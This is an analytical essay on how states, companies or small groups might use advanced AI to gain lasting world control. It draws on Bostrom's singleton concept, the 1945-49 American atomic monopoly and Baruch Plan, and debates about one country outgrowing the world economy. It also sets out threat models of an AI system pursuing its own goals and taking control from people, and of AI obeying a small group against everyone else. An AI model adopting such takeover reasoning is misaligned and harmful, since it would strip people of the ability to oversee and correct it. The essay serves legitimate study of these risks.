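# How states, companies or small groups could use advanced AI to gain lasting control of the world

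## What a world-governing singleton is, and how people could run one

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, borrowing it from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) named two powers that such an agency would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

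People could hold that position by using AI, although discussions of AI often picture a machine holding it. They might be a national government, the heads of a company, a dictator with a handful of associates, or the delegates to a world body. Whether people could reach such a position with the help of advanced AI, and then keep it, depends on armies, laws, economies and the loyalty of subordinates as well as on the machines.

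### Broader than a world government

Bostrom's definition does not specify who makes up the agency or how it decides. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. A singleton does not need a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those cultures and their shared values together as an agency. He says the same of a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, until outsiders find that it is in their interest to join.

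A singleton could contain many independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its direction. All singletons, however they are organized, can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each party gains by pressing ahead.

In some respects the definition is stricter than the ordinary idea of world government. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A world assembly would not qualify either if it could not stop a member state from arming against it.

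Bostrom (2017) returned to the point in an article on openness in AI development, writing that a singleton is consistent both with a future that many people shape together and with one that narrow interests capture. Someone could therefore oppose rule by a small group and still favour a singleton. The controllers, meaning the people whose decisions direct the top authority, might number anywhere from one person to several billion.

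### Reasons for and against wanting one

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. One is arms races, which are costly even without a war. He also cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists burn up the resources of space, and he worries that unguided evolution could lead a population to a terrible outcome. Another problem is extreme inequality, since a state, an elite or one individual might gain a decisive technology and use it against everybody else. Whoever did so might then form a singleton, but Bostrom replies that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally.

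The 2017 article makes the argument more concrete with a scenario in which biotechnology has made it cheap to engineer a devastating microorganism but prohibitively expensive to protect against it. In a world with many independent actors, somebody eventually releases the organism, whether by accident, in a war, in a blackmail attempt or out of apocalyptic conviction. Each additional actor with access to the technology makes a release harder to avoid.

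But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state stagnates or turns vicious today, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions still reach it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. Bostrom observes that none of this would happen in a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within itself to reduce the danger. He also warns that a singleton would add a layer of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could provoke powerful opponents.

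A singleton brings these benefits only if its controllers use their power to solve the problems in question, but any singleton, good or bad, removes outside correction. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who the controllers are.

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he considers this more likely than not. He points to the long movement from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend is a weak guide, since the break-up of the European colonial empires in the last century multiplied the number of sovereign states. He also argues that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might give one agency a lead that it could use to stop others from catching up, or that a catastrophe might create support for world institutions, as the two world wars did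 for the League of Nations and the United Nations. However, he thinks that wider use of cryptography might make centralised control harder.

### AI that rules, and people who rule through AI

The word "takeover" can refer to two different events. An AI system could pursue its own goals and take control from people, or certain people could use an AI that follows their instructions to take control from everyone else.

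Bostrom's 2017 article distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people or institutions such AI empowers use it for the common good. A machine takeover is a failure to solve the control problem, while a human takeover is a failure to solve the political problem. A human takeover also requires that somebody has solved the control problem at least well enough for their own purposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also lists takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as separate challenges.

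Experts disagree about the assumption that the AI would obey its operators. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others, and an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of the AI and perishes or becomes permanently powerless. Adherents of the two largely agree about how fast and how far AI will progress, but disagree about whether the operators will have the technical means to control it. In a third view, the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but gives nobody the military means to prevail over everyone else, which is the main thing a would-be world ruler of either kind would need.

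A human-run singleton therefore needs AI systems that carry out their controllers' orders even when those orders harm other people or break the law. The systems must keep doing so once their abilities exceed what the controllers can check. They must also obey only these people, not a court, a rival faction or an intruder who has broken into the command system. Whether AI would obey in this way is contested. If it did, research that made AI more reliably obedient would lower the risk of a machine takeover, but it would do nothing by itself to prevent a human takeover and could make one easier.

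The line between the two is not always clear. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a company that sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each of which adapts it to its own goals. In some sense that company's AI has taken over the world, yet the systems act on behalf of much of society. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing whose decisions the most capable AI carries out, not just who owns or uses it.

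### The capabilities behind the arguments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse define it more exactly, as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AGI could replace analysts, programmers and officials whose cooperation a would-be ruler would otherwise need. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts in nearly all fields. It could also supply weapons, defences or plans that rivals cannot answer in time.

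A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that begins when AI automates the research that improves AI software. Better software produces better artificial researchers, which then improve the software further without needing more chips. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, a condition most inventions don't meet. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959 that saved time for researchers everywhere, including those designing the next photocopier, but whose feedback effect died out almost instantly. They give AI a roughly even chance of meeting the condition, based on estimates of past efficiency gains in several kinds of software.

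An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which production grows faster and faster once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. Human labour limits growth today, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example without that limit, in which automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years and three-quarters of them work on making more factories. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. They think later doublings could take months or less, but they don't name a peak rate with confidence. They expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

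Either explosion might produce what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, what counts as such an advantage depends on the era, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice now. The entry adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from every attack that others can mount, now or later.

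The researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could get so far. In a dissent that Grace published alongside her summary, he argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally gains most by selling or leasing what it has. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He allowed that the resources that matter could change abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what counted, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent. Christiano's objection applies most to companies and small groups that start with a tiny share of world output, and less to a large state.

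Lock-in means that some feature of the world, such as who rules or by which values, is very likely to persist for a very long time. It can happen without a singleton, for instance if a religious community used future neuroscience to keep its members' beliefs from changing. A singleton can also exist without lock-in, since an elected world government might vote to dissolve itself.

### An advantage, a seizure of power and a lasting order

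If a country's AI systems found a way to disable every rival's missiles before launch, and the rivals needed two years to find a countermeasure, the country would have a decisive strategic advantage for those two years. Its government might still not use that advantage, because the cabinet was divided, voters would object or the method might fail, and the world would then be much the same when the two years ended.

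Suppose instead that the government uses its advantage to seize power by issuing an ultimatum, disarming the other powers and putting its own officials in charge of their ministries. Eight years later the head of government dies, two commanders each claim the automated forces, and several provinces break away. The government seized power but did not establish a lasting order.

Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from using it. On Grace's account of his chapter, he thought a superintelligent machine was more likely than a human group to turn such an advantage into a singleton. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article on his ideas, illustrates one reason by noting that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, while a machine might not be. For human controllers, this caution is an obstacle in addition to the technical ones.

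Some writers include willingness to act in the definition of decisive strategic advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an undated blog post, reserves the term for an actor with both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. This is useful because a weapon coerces nobody if its owner would never use it. But evidence about what a technology can do comes from engineering and military analysis, while evidence about what leaders will do comes from politics and history. Using one term for both ability and will makes it harder to see which of them an argument has supported.

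### Four questions for every case

An American government with the only atomic bombs, a company with the best AI and a treaty organisation with worldwide powers have little in common, but we can compare them by asking the same four questions about each.

The number of people who build an AI system is a poor guide to how many would control the authority. As Grace notes, Bostrom distinguishes the group that works on an AI project from the group that controls it. The controlling group may be smaller, as when five people direct a system that thousands of engineers built, or larger, as when a parliament controls a system that a small team built.

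People could come to run a singleton through force, economic growth that leaves everyone else behind, the capture of an existing state from within, or consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two broad ways explosive growth could lead to global government. One country or coalition could become much stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger common institutions to manage the change. The route affects the number of controllers, because an agreement among states includes many parties, most of which a coup would exclude.

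One test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* is how long an actor would need to hold the AI to consolidate control. A rogue employee might have it for a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup for a few days. If consolidating control takes years, rivals have time to notice, copy the technology or retaliate. The pace of AI progress also matters. The first project may have no close competitor if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within weeks, but if that takes months or years, several projects may advance side by side, with none gaining a commanding lead.

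Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they grew. No government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no precedent to check this against. Amadori and colleagues point out that even a state that won an AI race might not stay stable at home. Beating foreign rivals does not determine who commands the AI systems, or who takes over when the first controllers die.

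## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In the four years between, only the United States had bombs that could each destroy a city. Generals, journalists and philosophers urged Washington to use its lead before it ran out, and the American government proposed a world authority over atomic energy. But no war followed, the authority was never created, and no singleton formed. Advanced AI might remove some of the obstacles that stopped the Americans, such as the shortage of bombs, but perhaps not others, such as voters' wish to bring their soldiers home.

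### A small arsenal that few people could count

The American stockpile held two bombs in 1945, thirteen in 1947 and 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, and the department warned that it might revise its own. The arsenal was tiny until 1948 by either count.

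| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The average bomb had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT in 1945 and about 25,000 tons in 1949, so almost all the growth in total yield came from building more bombs. The United States had no long-range missiles in these years, so aircraft had to carry every bomb to its target. In 1946 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, counted long-range bombers and bases "covering half the globe" among the American advantages.

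The Americans knew little about the targets they would have to hit. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period written for its lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report that the American government had little information about the Soviet bomb programme. Many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

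Few Americans knew the size of their arsenal either. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon had been the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, but he said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. Most people who argued in public about using the monopoly therefore did not know how small the arsenal was.

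### Threatening war to keep the lead

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe list many Americans who favoured force against the Soviet Union while it had no bomb, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. The political scientist James Burnham wanted to subvert the Soviet state and, if that failed, to bomb its military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, didn't go that far, but in 1947 he called the time before any rival could attack with atomic weapons "our years of opportunity".

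The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most often cited advocate, but what he advocated is still disputed. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressuring the Soviet Union to sign the American control plan. A writer in The Spectator (1947) heard him explain how this might work. The "good nations" would first form a federation with overwhelming economic and military power, then tell the other nations to join their world government or be compelled by force. The suggestion shocked some of the liberals in the room.

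Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted a conditional threat meant to prevent war. But a man who attended one of Russell's speeches remembered him concluding that America should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In a 1959 BBC interview quoted in The Spectator (1996), Russell agreed that he had advocated a preventive war and added, "I don't repent of it." Blitz thinks Russell misdescribed his earlier position in such answers. Hayhurst reports that Russell later called the proposal the worst thing he ever said.

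The fairest reading is that Russell called for a threat of war and accepted that someone might have to carry it out. This differs from asking for an immediate attack, but a threat works only if the other side believes it, and Stalin might have refused. Of all the proposals for using force, Russell's came closest to a plan for a singleton, because he wanted the coalition to create a world government that no country could stay out of, rather than only delay one rival's bomb.

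### The Baruch Plan

The alternative was to give the monopoly to an international body. In March 1946 a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that the United Nations own the world's uranium and run every atomic plant with a military use. The group wanted to spread those plants across many countries so that no single state would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

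Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned this into a tougher official proposal. He presented it on 14 June 1946, in the speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. Its main terms were these:

- **Ownership and inspection.** An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could endanger world security, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. It would license and inspect everything else, with a right of access to every country. Inspectors would have an easier job than under a simple ban, because any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be a violation by its mere existence.
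- **Sanctions.** The treaty would fix penalties in advance for holding a bomb or the material for one, for seizing the Authority's property, for obstructing its work and for running a dangerous project without its licence.
- **The veto.** Each of the five great powers could ordinarily block action by the UN Security Council, but none could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, since a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.
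- **Stages.** The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

The Authority would not have been a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since it would have had no power over taxation or territory and no army to defend its supremacy. To punish a great power, it would have needed other great powers to go to war. Critics including Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann therefore thought Baruch's campaign against the veto was pointless, because if a major state broke the treaty, the others could fight it regardless of the Security Council's rules. The Authority would have been at most the first piece of a singleton, and whichever governments commanded a majority at the United Nations would have controlled the Authority.

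In 1946 those governments were the United States and its allies. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would in reality be American. Wallace pointed out another flaw. The Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which American bombers would have needed to know to attack them.

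Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech. Under it, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The US government could not accept the plan because the United States would have had to disarm first, with little assurance about what the Soviet Union was doing.

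The Soviet position on inspection then shifted somewhat. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved, according to papers from Stalin's archive summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. However, these bodies would have worked within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

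On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing the American plan, according to the newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan never took effect.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for any of several reasons, so better diplomacy would probably not have rescued the plan. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival. Any sequence of stages left one side exposed for a time. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that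 he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

### Why no ultimatum followed

The military case for an attack was weak for most of the period. The Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still won the war. Nine or thirteen bombs of the Nagasaki type would have done terrible damage, but they might not have forced a surrender, and they could not have held territory. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that even limited strikes would probably have started a general war in which Soviet forces overran Europe and parts of Asia. Protecting the monopoly would then have meant losing the allies the United States was trying to defend.

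The bomb also brought little influence without an explicit threat. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came to support international control late in 1945 after finding that having the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

The American public wanted demobilisation and did not want another great war. Some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Many also believed that alliances and the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, could contain Soviet expansion at far lower cost than a war.

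Overconfidence may also have restrained the United States, since officials who expected another decade of safety had little reason to start a war to prolong the monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project that built the bomb, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would most probably last until 1956. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was nearly right.

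Spies helped the Soviet Union to catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed on information from the Manhattan Project, and Molotov showed selected spy reports to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, according to TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb*. The American government revealed more in August 1945 when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The Soviet Union still had to spend heavily to build a weapon, and one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that its programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. It was determined and had enough money, so it would probably have caught up without the spies, though it would have taken longer than the four years it did.

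A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would have needed a large arsenal, a belief that time was short and a public willing to fight. The United States never had all three while the monopoly lasted. The arsenal was small until 1948. The sense of urgency came with the Soviet test, which ended the monopoly. Public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950.

One participant in an online discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought the United States probably had a decisive strategic advantage but declined to use it, and could have prevented the Soviet Union from developing the bomb. Another suggested that killing millions of people outside self-defence would have been politically unacceptable, so what counts as a decisive advantage depends partly on values. The stockpile figures make the first participant's view doubtful for the years before 1948. It is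 more plausible that in 1948 and 1949 the Americans could have crippled the Soviet bomb programme, if they had found its plants and accepted the loss of much of Europe. Even that would not have given them control of the world. Britain, an ally, had restarted its own project and tested a bomb in 1952, so a lasting American monopoly would have required stopping allies as well as enemies from building bombs for decades.

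### What advanced AI might change

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the episode to explain why people with a great advantage may not turn it into a singleton. In Dialogue Review's account, fear of losing helped restrain the Americans. Factions within human organisations may also undermine a campaign, and a nuclear first strike would have killed vast numbers of people, cost an immense amount of money and lost a great deal of public support. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine pursuing its own goals might face none of these restraints.

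The argument is weaker for people who use AI as an instrument. A president advised by a superintelligence might still be unwilling to risk the country, though better forecasts might persuade him that the risk is small. AI systems could replace officers and officials who might leak plans or refuse orders, but they would not settle disagreements within the cabinet. AI could make the most difference by reducing the harm that acting would cause. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything. A government with that ability would avoid the main moral objection of the 1940s and much of the domestic one. Nobody has shown that such a capability is possible.

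Shulman (2011) argues that if an intelligence explosion accelerated progress enough, a leading power could turn its lead into a lasting monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its atomic one. A two-year lead meant little when factories produced bombs a few at a time, but it would matter far more if the leader could make decades of technical progress in that time and also build the weapons it designed.

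Once a state can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little strategic value. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off in the same way. The Soviet Union largely restored the balance by reaching the level at which the United States had started, but this might therefore not be enough for a follower in an AI race.

Other differences make a monopoly harder to keep. Governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s, whereas private companies develop most AI. The science of AI is also more public, and entering the field costs less. A spy in 1945 could carry away drawings, but his government still had to build reactors and separate uranium, whereas a thief who copied a finished AI system would need only enough computers to run it. A would-be ruler today also starts from a worse position than Truman did, because several rivals already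 have nuclear weapons.

Anyone who tried to create an AI authority by agreement would face largely the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan. Someone would still have to disclose or disarm first. Inspection could be harder, since progress in software is more difficult to detect from outside than a nuclear test or a missile deployment. AI might help with inspection, and it might also make it easier to watch allies and enemies indefinitely. A lasting American monopoly would have required such surveillance, which no American government of the 1940s tried to undertake.

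## One country outgrows the rest of the world

The United States would probably have had to fight a war to keep its atomic monopoly in the late 1940s. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks whether a country that led in AI could keep its lead without war, by growing until its economy dwarfed every other. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China likely could, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. Critics have added that a country with a huge economy may still be unable to coerce a state with nuclear weapons.

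### How a lead in output could widen

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size doesn't change. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the ratio will be the same in a century.

Davidson expects AGI and capable robots to break this pattern by setting off an industrial explosion, since a country could then spend its output on more labour as well as more machines. Growth then becomes superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises over time. Davidson illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

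Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time that has passed, and k is a constant. Under this equation, the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, t is measured in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first, the larger grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent.

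| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio | Larger country's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The smaller country's output nearly doubles in 49 years, but by then its growth rate is only about 2 per cent, while the larger country's has reached 100 per cent. In year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe the years before technology or resources limit growth.

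The smaller country in this example follows the same growth path as the larger one, 50 years behind. Davidson gives a less extreme case in which the leader's economy is 50 per cent bigger and both grow at 3 per cent a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. The leader stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up in both countries. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times bigger and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output. Davidson thinks it plausible that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

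### Doubts about explosive growth

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth anywhere near this much, as Davidson acknowledges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to be growing by only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050, with an 80 per cent interval from 1 to 7 per cent.

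Output that doubles every two years grows by about 41 per cent a year. At a steady 7 per cent, the top of the economists' range, a 14-year lead would make the leader's economy 2.6 times the size of the follower's, compared with 1.5 times at 3 per cent. That would be a considerable advantage, but far smaller than Davidson's argument needs. The economists pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

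Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, offer a formal reason for doubt. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the scarcest task limits the whole. A parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and a value below one means that every task is a potential "weak link". If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, total output would rise by a factor of

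(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Cognitive work that AI could do might make up a third of the American economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between that work and other work, is 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited amounts of the cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But if σ is 0.75, output would more than triple.

Their simulations, which they describe as preliminary, let automation speed up research and research speed up automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and output becomes infinite around 2060. But if some essential tasks always need people, output stays finite and growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

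Other economists expect more growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two effects to the analysis, since advances in one field of research can speed up others and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's model, growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation, this happens within six years, after AI has taken over all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

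Such models may exaggerate what a large number of artificial researchers could do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that work can be divided this way without limit. Epoch AI considers that assumption implausible, but still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion.

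The two camps disagree mainly about whether and when full automation will come, and less about what it would do. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once the last weak link is automated, and Davidson assumes that AI and robots can do both the cognitive and the physical work. Total output may also be the wrong thing to measure, because output of chips, robots and weapons matters more for world domination. A country that still needed people to teach its children and nurse its elderly might show modest GDP growth while its output of those goods doubled every year.

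Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects on historical grounds that if growth fed on itself without limit, the incomes of rich and poor countries should have moved apart, whereas they have tended to converge. Davidson could answer that the feedback he describes begins only when machines can replace workers, so earlier decades could not have shown it. But the convergence happened largely because poorer countries adopted technology that others had invented, and they could keep doing so after AGI.

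### Trade and the need for half of world output

The growth equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade, and under superexponential growth the biggest trading bloc would grow fastest. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If all other countries traded among themselves and had the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

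He thinks the country that leads in AI might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, which he uses as a guide to what the industrial revolution did for the country that led it. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. An eightfold rise in that ratio would make it eight to three, or about 72 per cent of world output. The same calculation gives China, which starts at around 20 per cent, a share of two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with less than a tenth of world output, and a share of 1 per cent is much easier to multiply by eight than a share of 25 per cent.

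A bloc could start closer to the goal. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would fall below half if Canada alone stayed out.

No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories run by TSMC in Taiwan, and many other suppliers. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more chips. Davidson replies that the interruption would hurt everyone. If output fell to a third everywhere, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half afterwards. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. If its economy doubled every year, or even every week, it would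 soon make up the loss.

This reply assumes that the leader would suffer no more than its rivals. If the leader started with 60 per cent of world output, and its output fell by two-thirds while the rest of the world's fell by a third, its share would drop to 43 per cent. It would then lose the majority its plan depended on. This risk would be greatest for a country that led in software but bought its most advanced equipment abroad.

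Davidson also expects the leader to bargain. By threatening to grow without the others, it might get them to keep trading on terms that still let it outgrow them. For this to work, the others would have to accept a deal that made them richer at first but eventually left them insignificant. They would be more likely to accept if they had no other source of comparable technology.

### Copying the leader

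Followers can grow quickly by adopting what the leader has already worked out, as Japan, South Korea and China did in the twentieth century. Davidson considers this technological diffusion the most serious objection to his argument, and the one he is least certain about.

Ideas spread through ordinary business as well as theft. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

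Private companies have little reason to stop their technology from spreading abroad. If an American firm sells an advanced machine to a German one, both gain, but other German firms also learn something about how to make it. The sale raises American income but reduces the American share of future world output. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to forbid many profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a while. Davidson expects such a policy to meet resistance from competing American companies and from a public attached to prosperity and democratic allies.

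AI might even spread production more widely. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI would be most valuable when combined with them, for example by telling workers in a German plant how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Most of the first advanced robots would then be abroad, and they would build the next generation there too. American companies might still own the plants or take most of the profit, but foreign governments could tax them.

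Davidson sees two ways a country might make the effort anyway. A small group that had taken over the American state could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and could block any sale it disliked. Or the United States and its allies could restrict access to AGI in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, building on existing US export controls on AI chips. He thinks the second is more likely.

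Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that Davidson had overestimated how much rivals would copy, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If Chinese research ran at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to study a new Chinese product and build their own version, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Kokotajlo argued that automation would also reduce leaks, because employees would no longer know the important secrets, a foreign government could not plant a human spy among AI systems in a data centre, and a developer could stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop an entire industry of people.

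Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before the others, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example was Israel with a six-month lead. He conceded that the United States, with far more computing power, would probably close such a gap quickly in practice.

Davidson answered that the followers would have capable AI too. If AI made invention 100 times faster, it should also speed up copying, since the copier does the same kind of work and has the finished product to learn from. He accepted that spying would decline, but thought sales and publications had always spread more technology than spying had.

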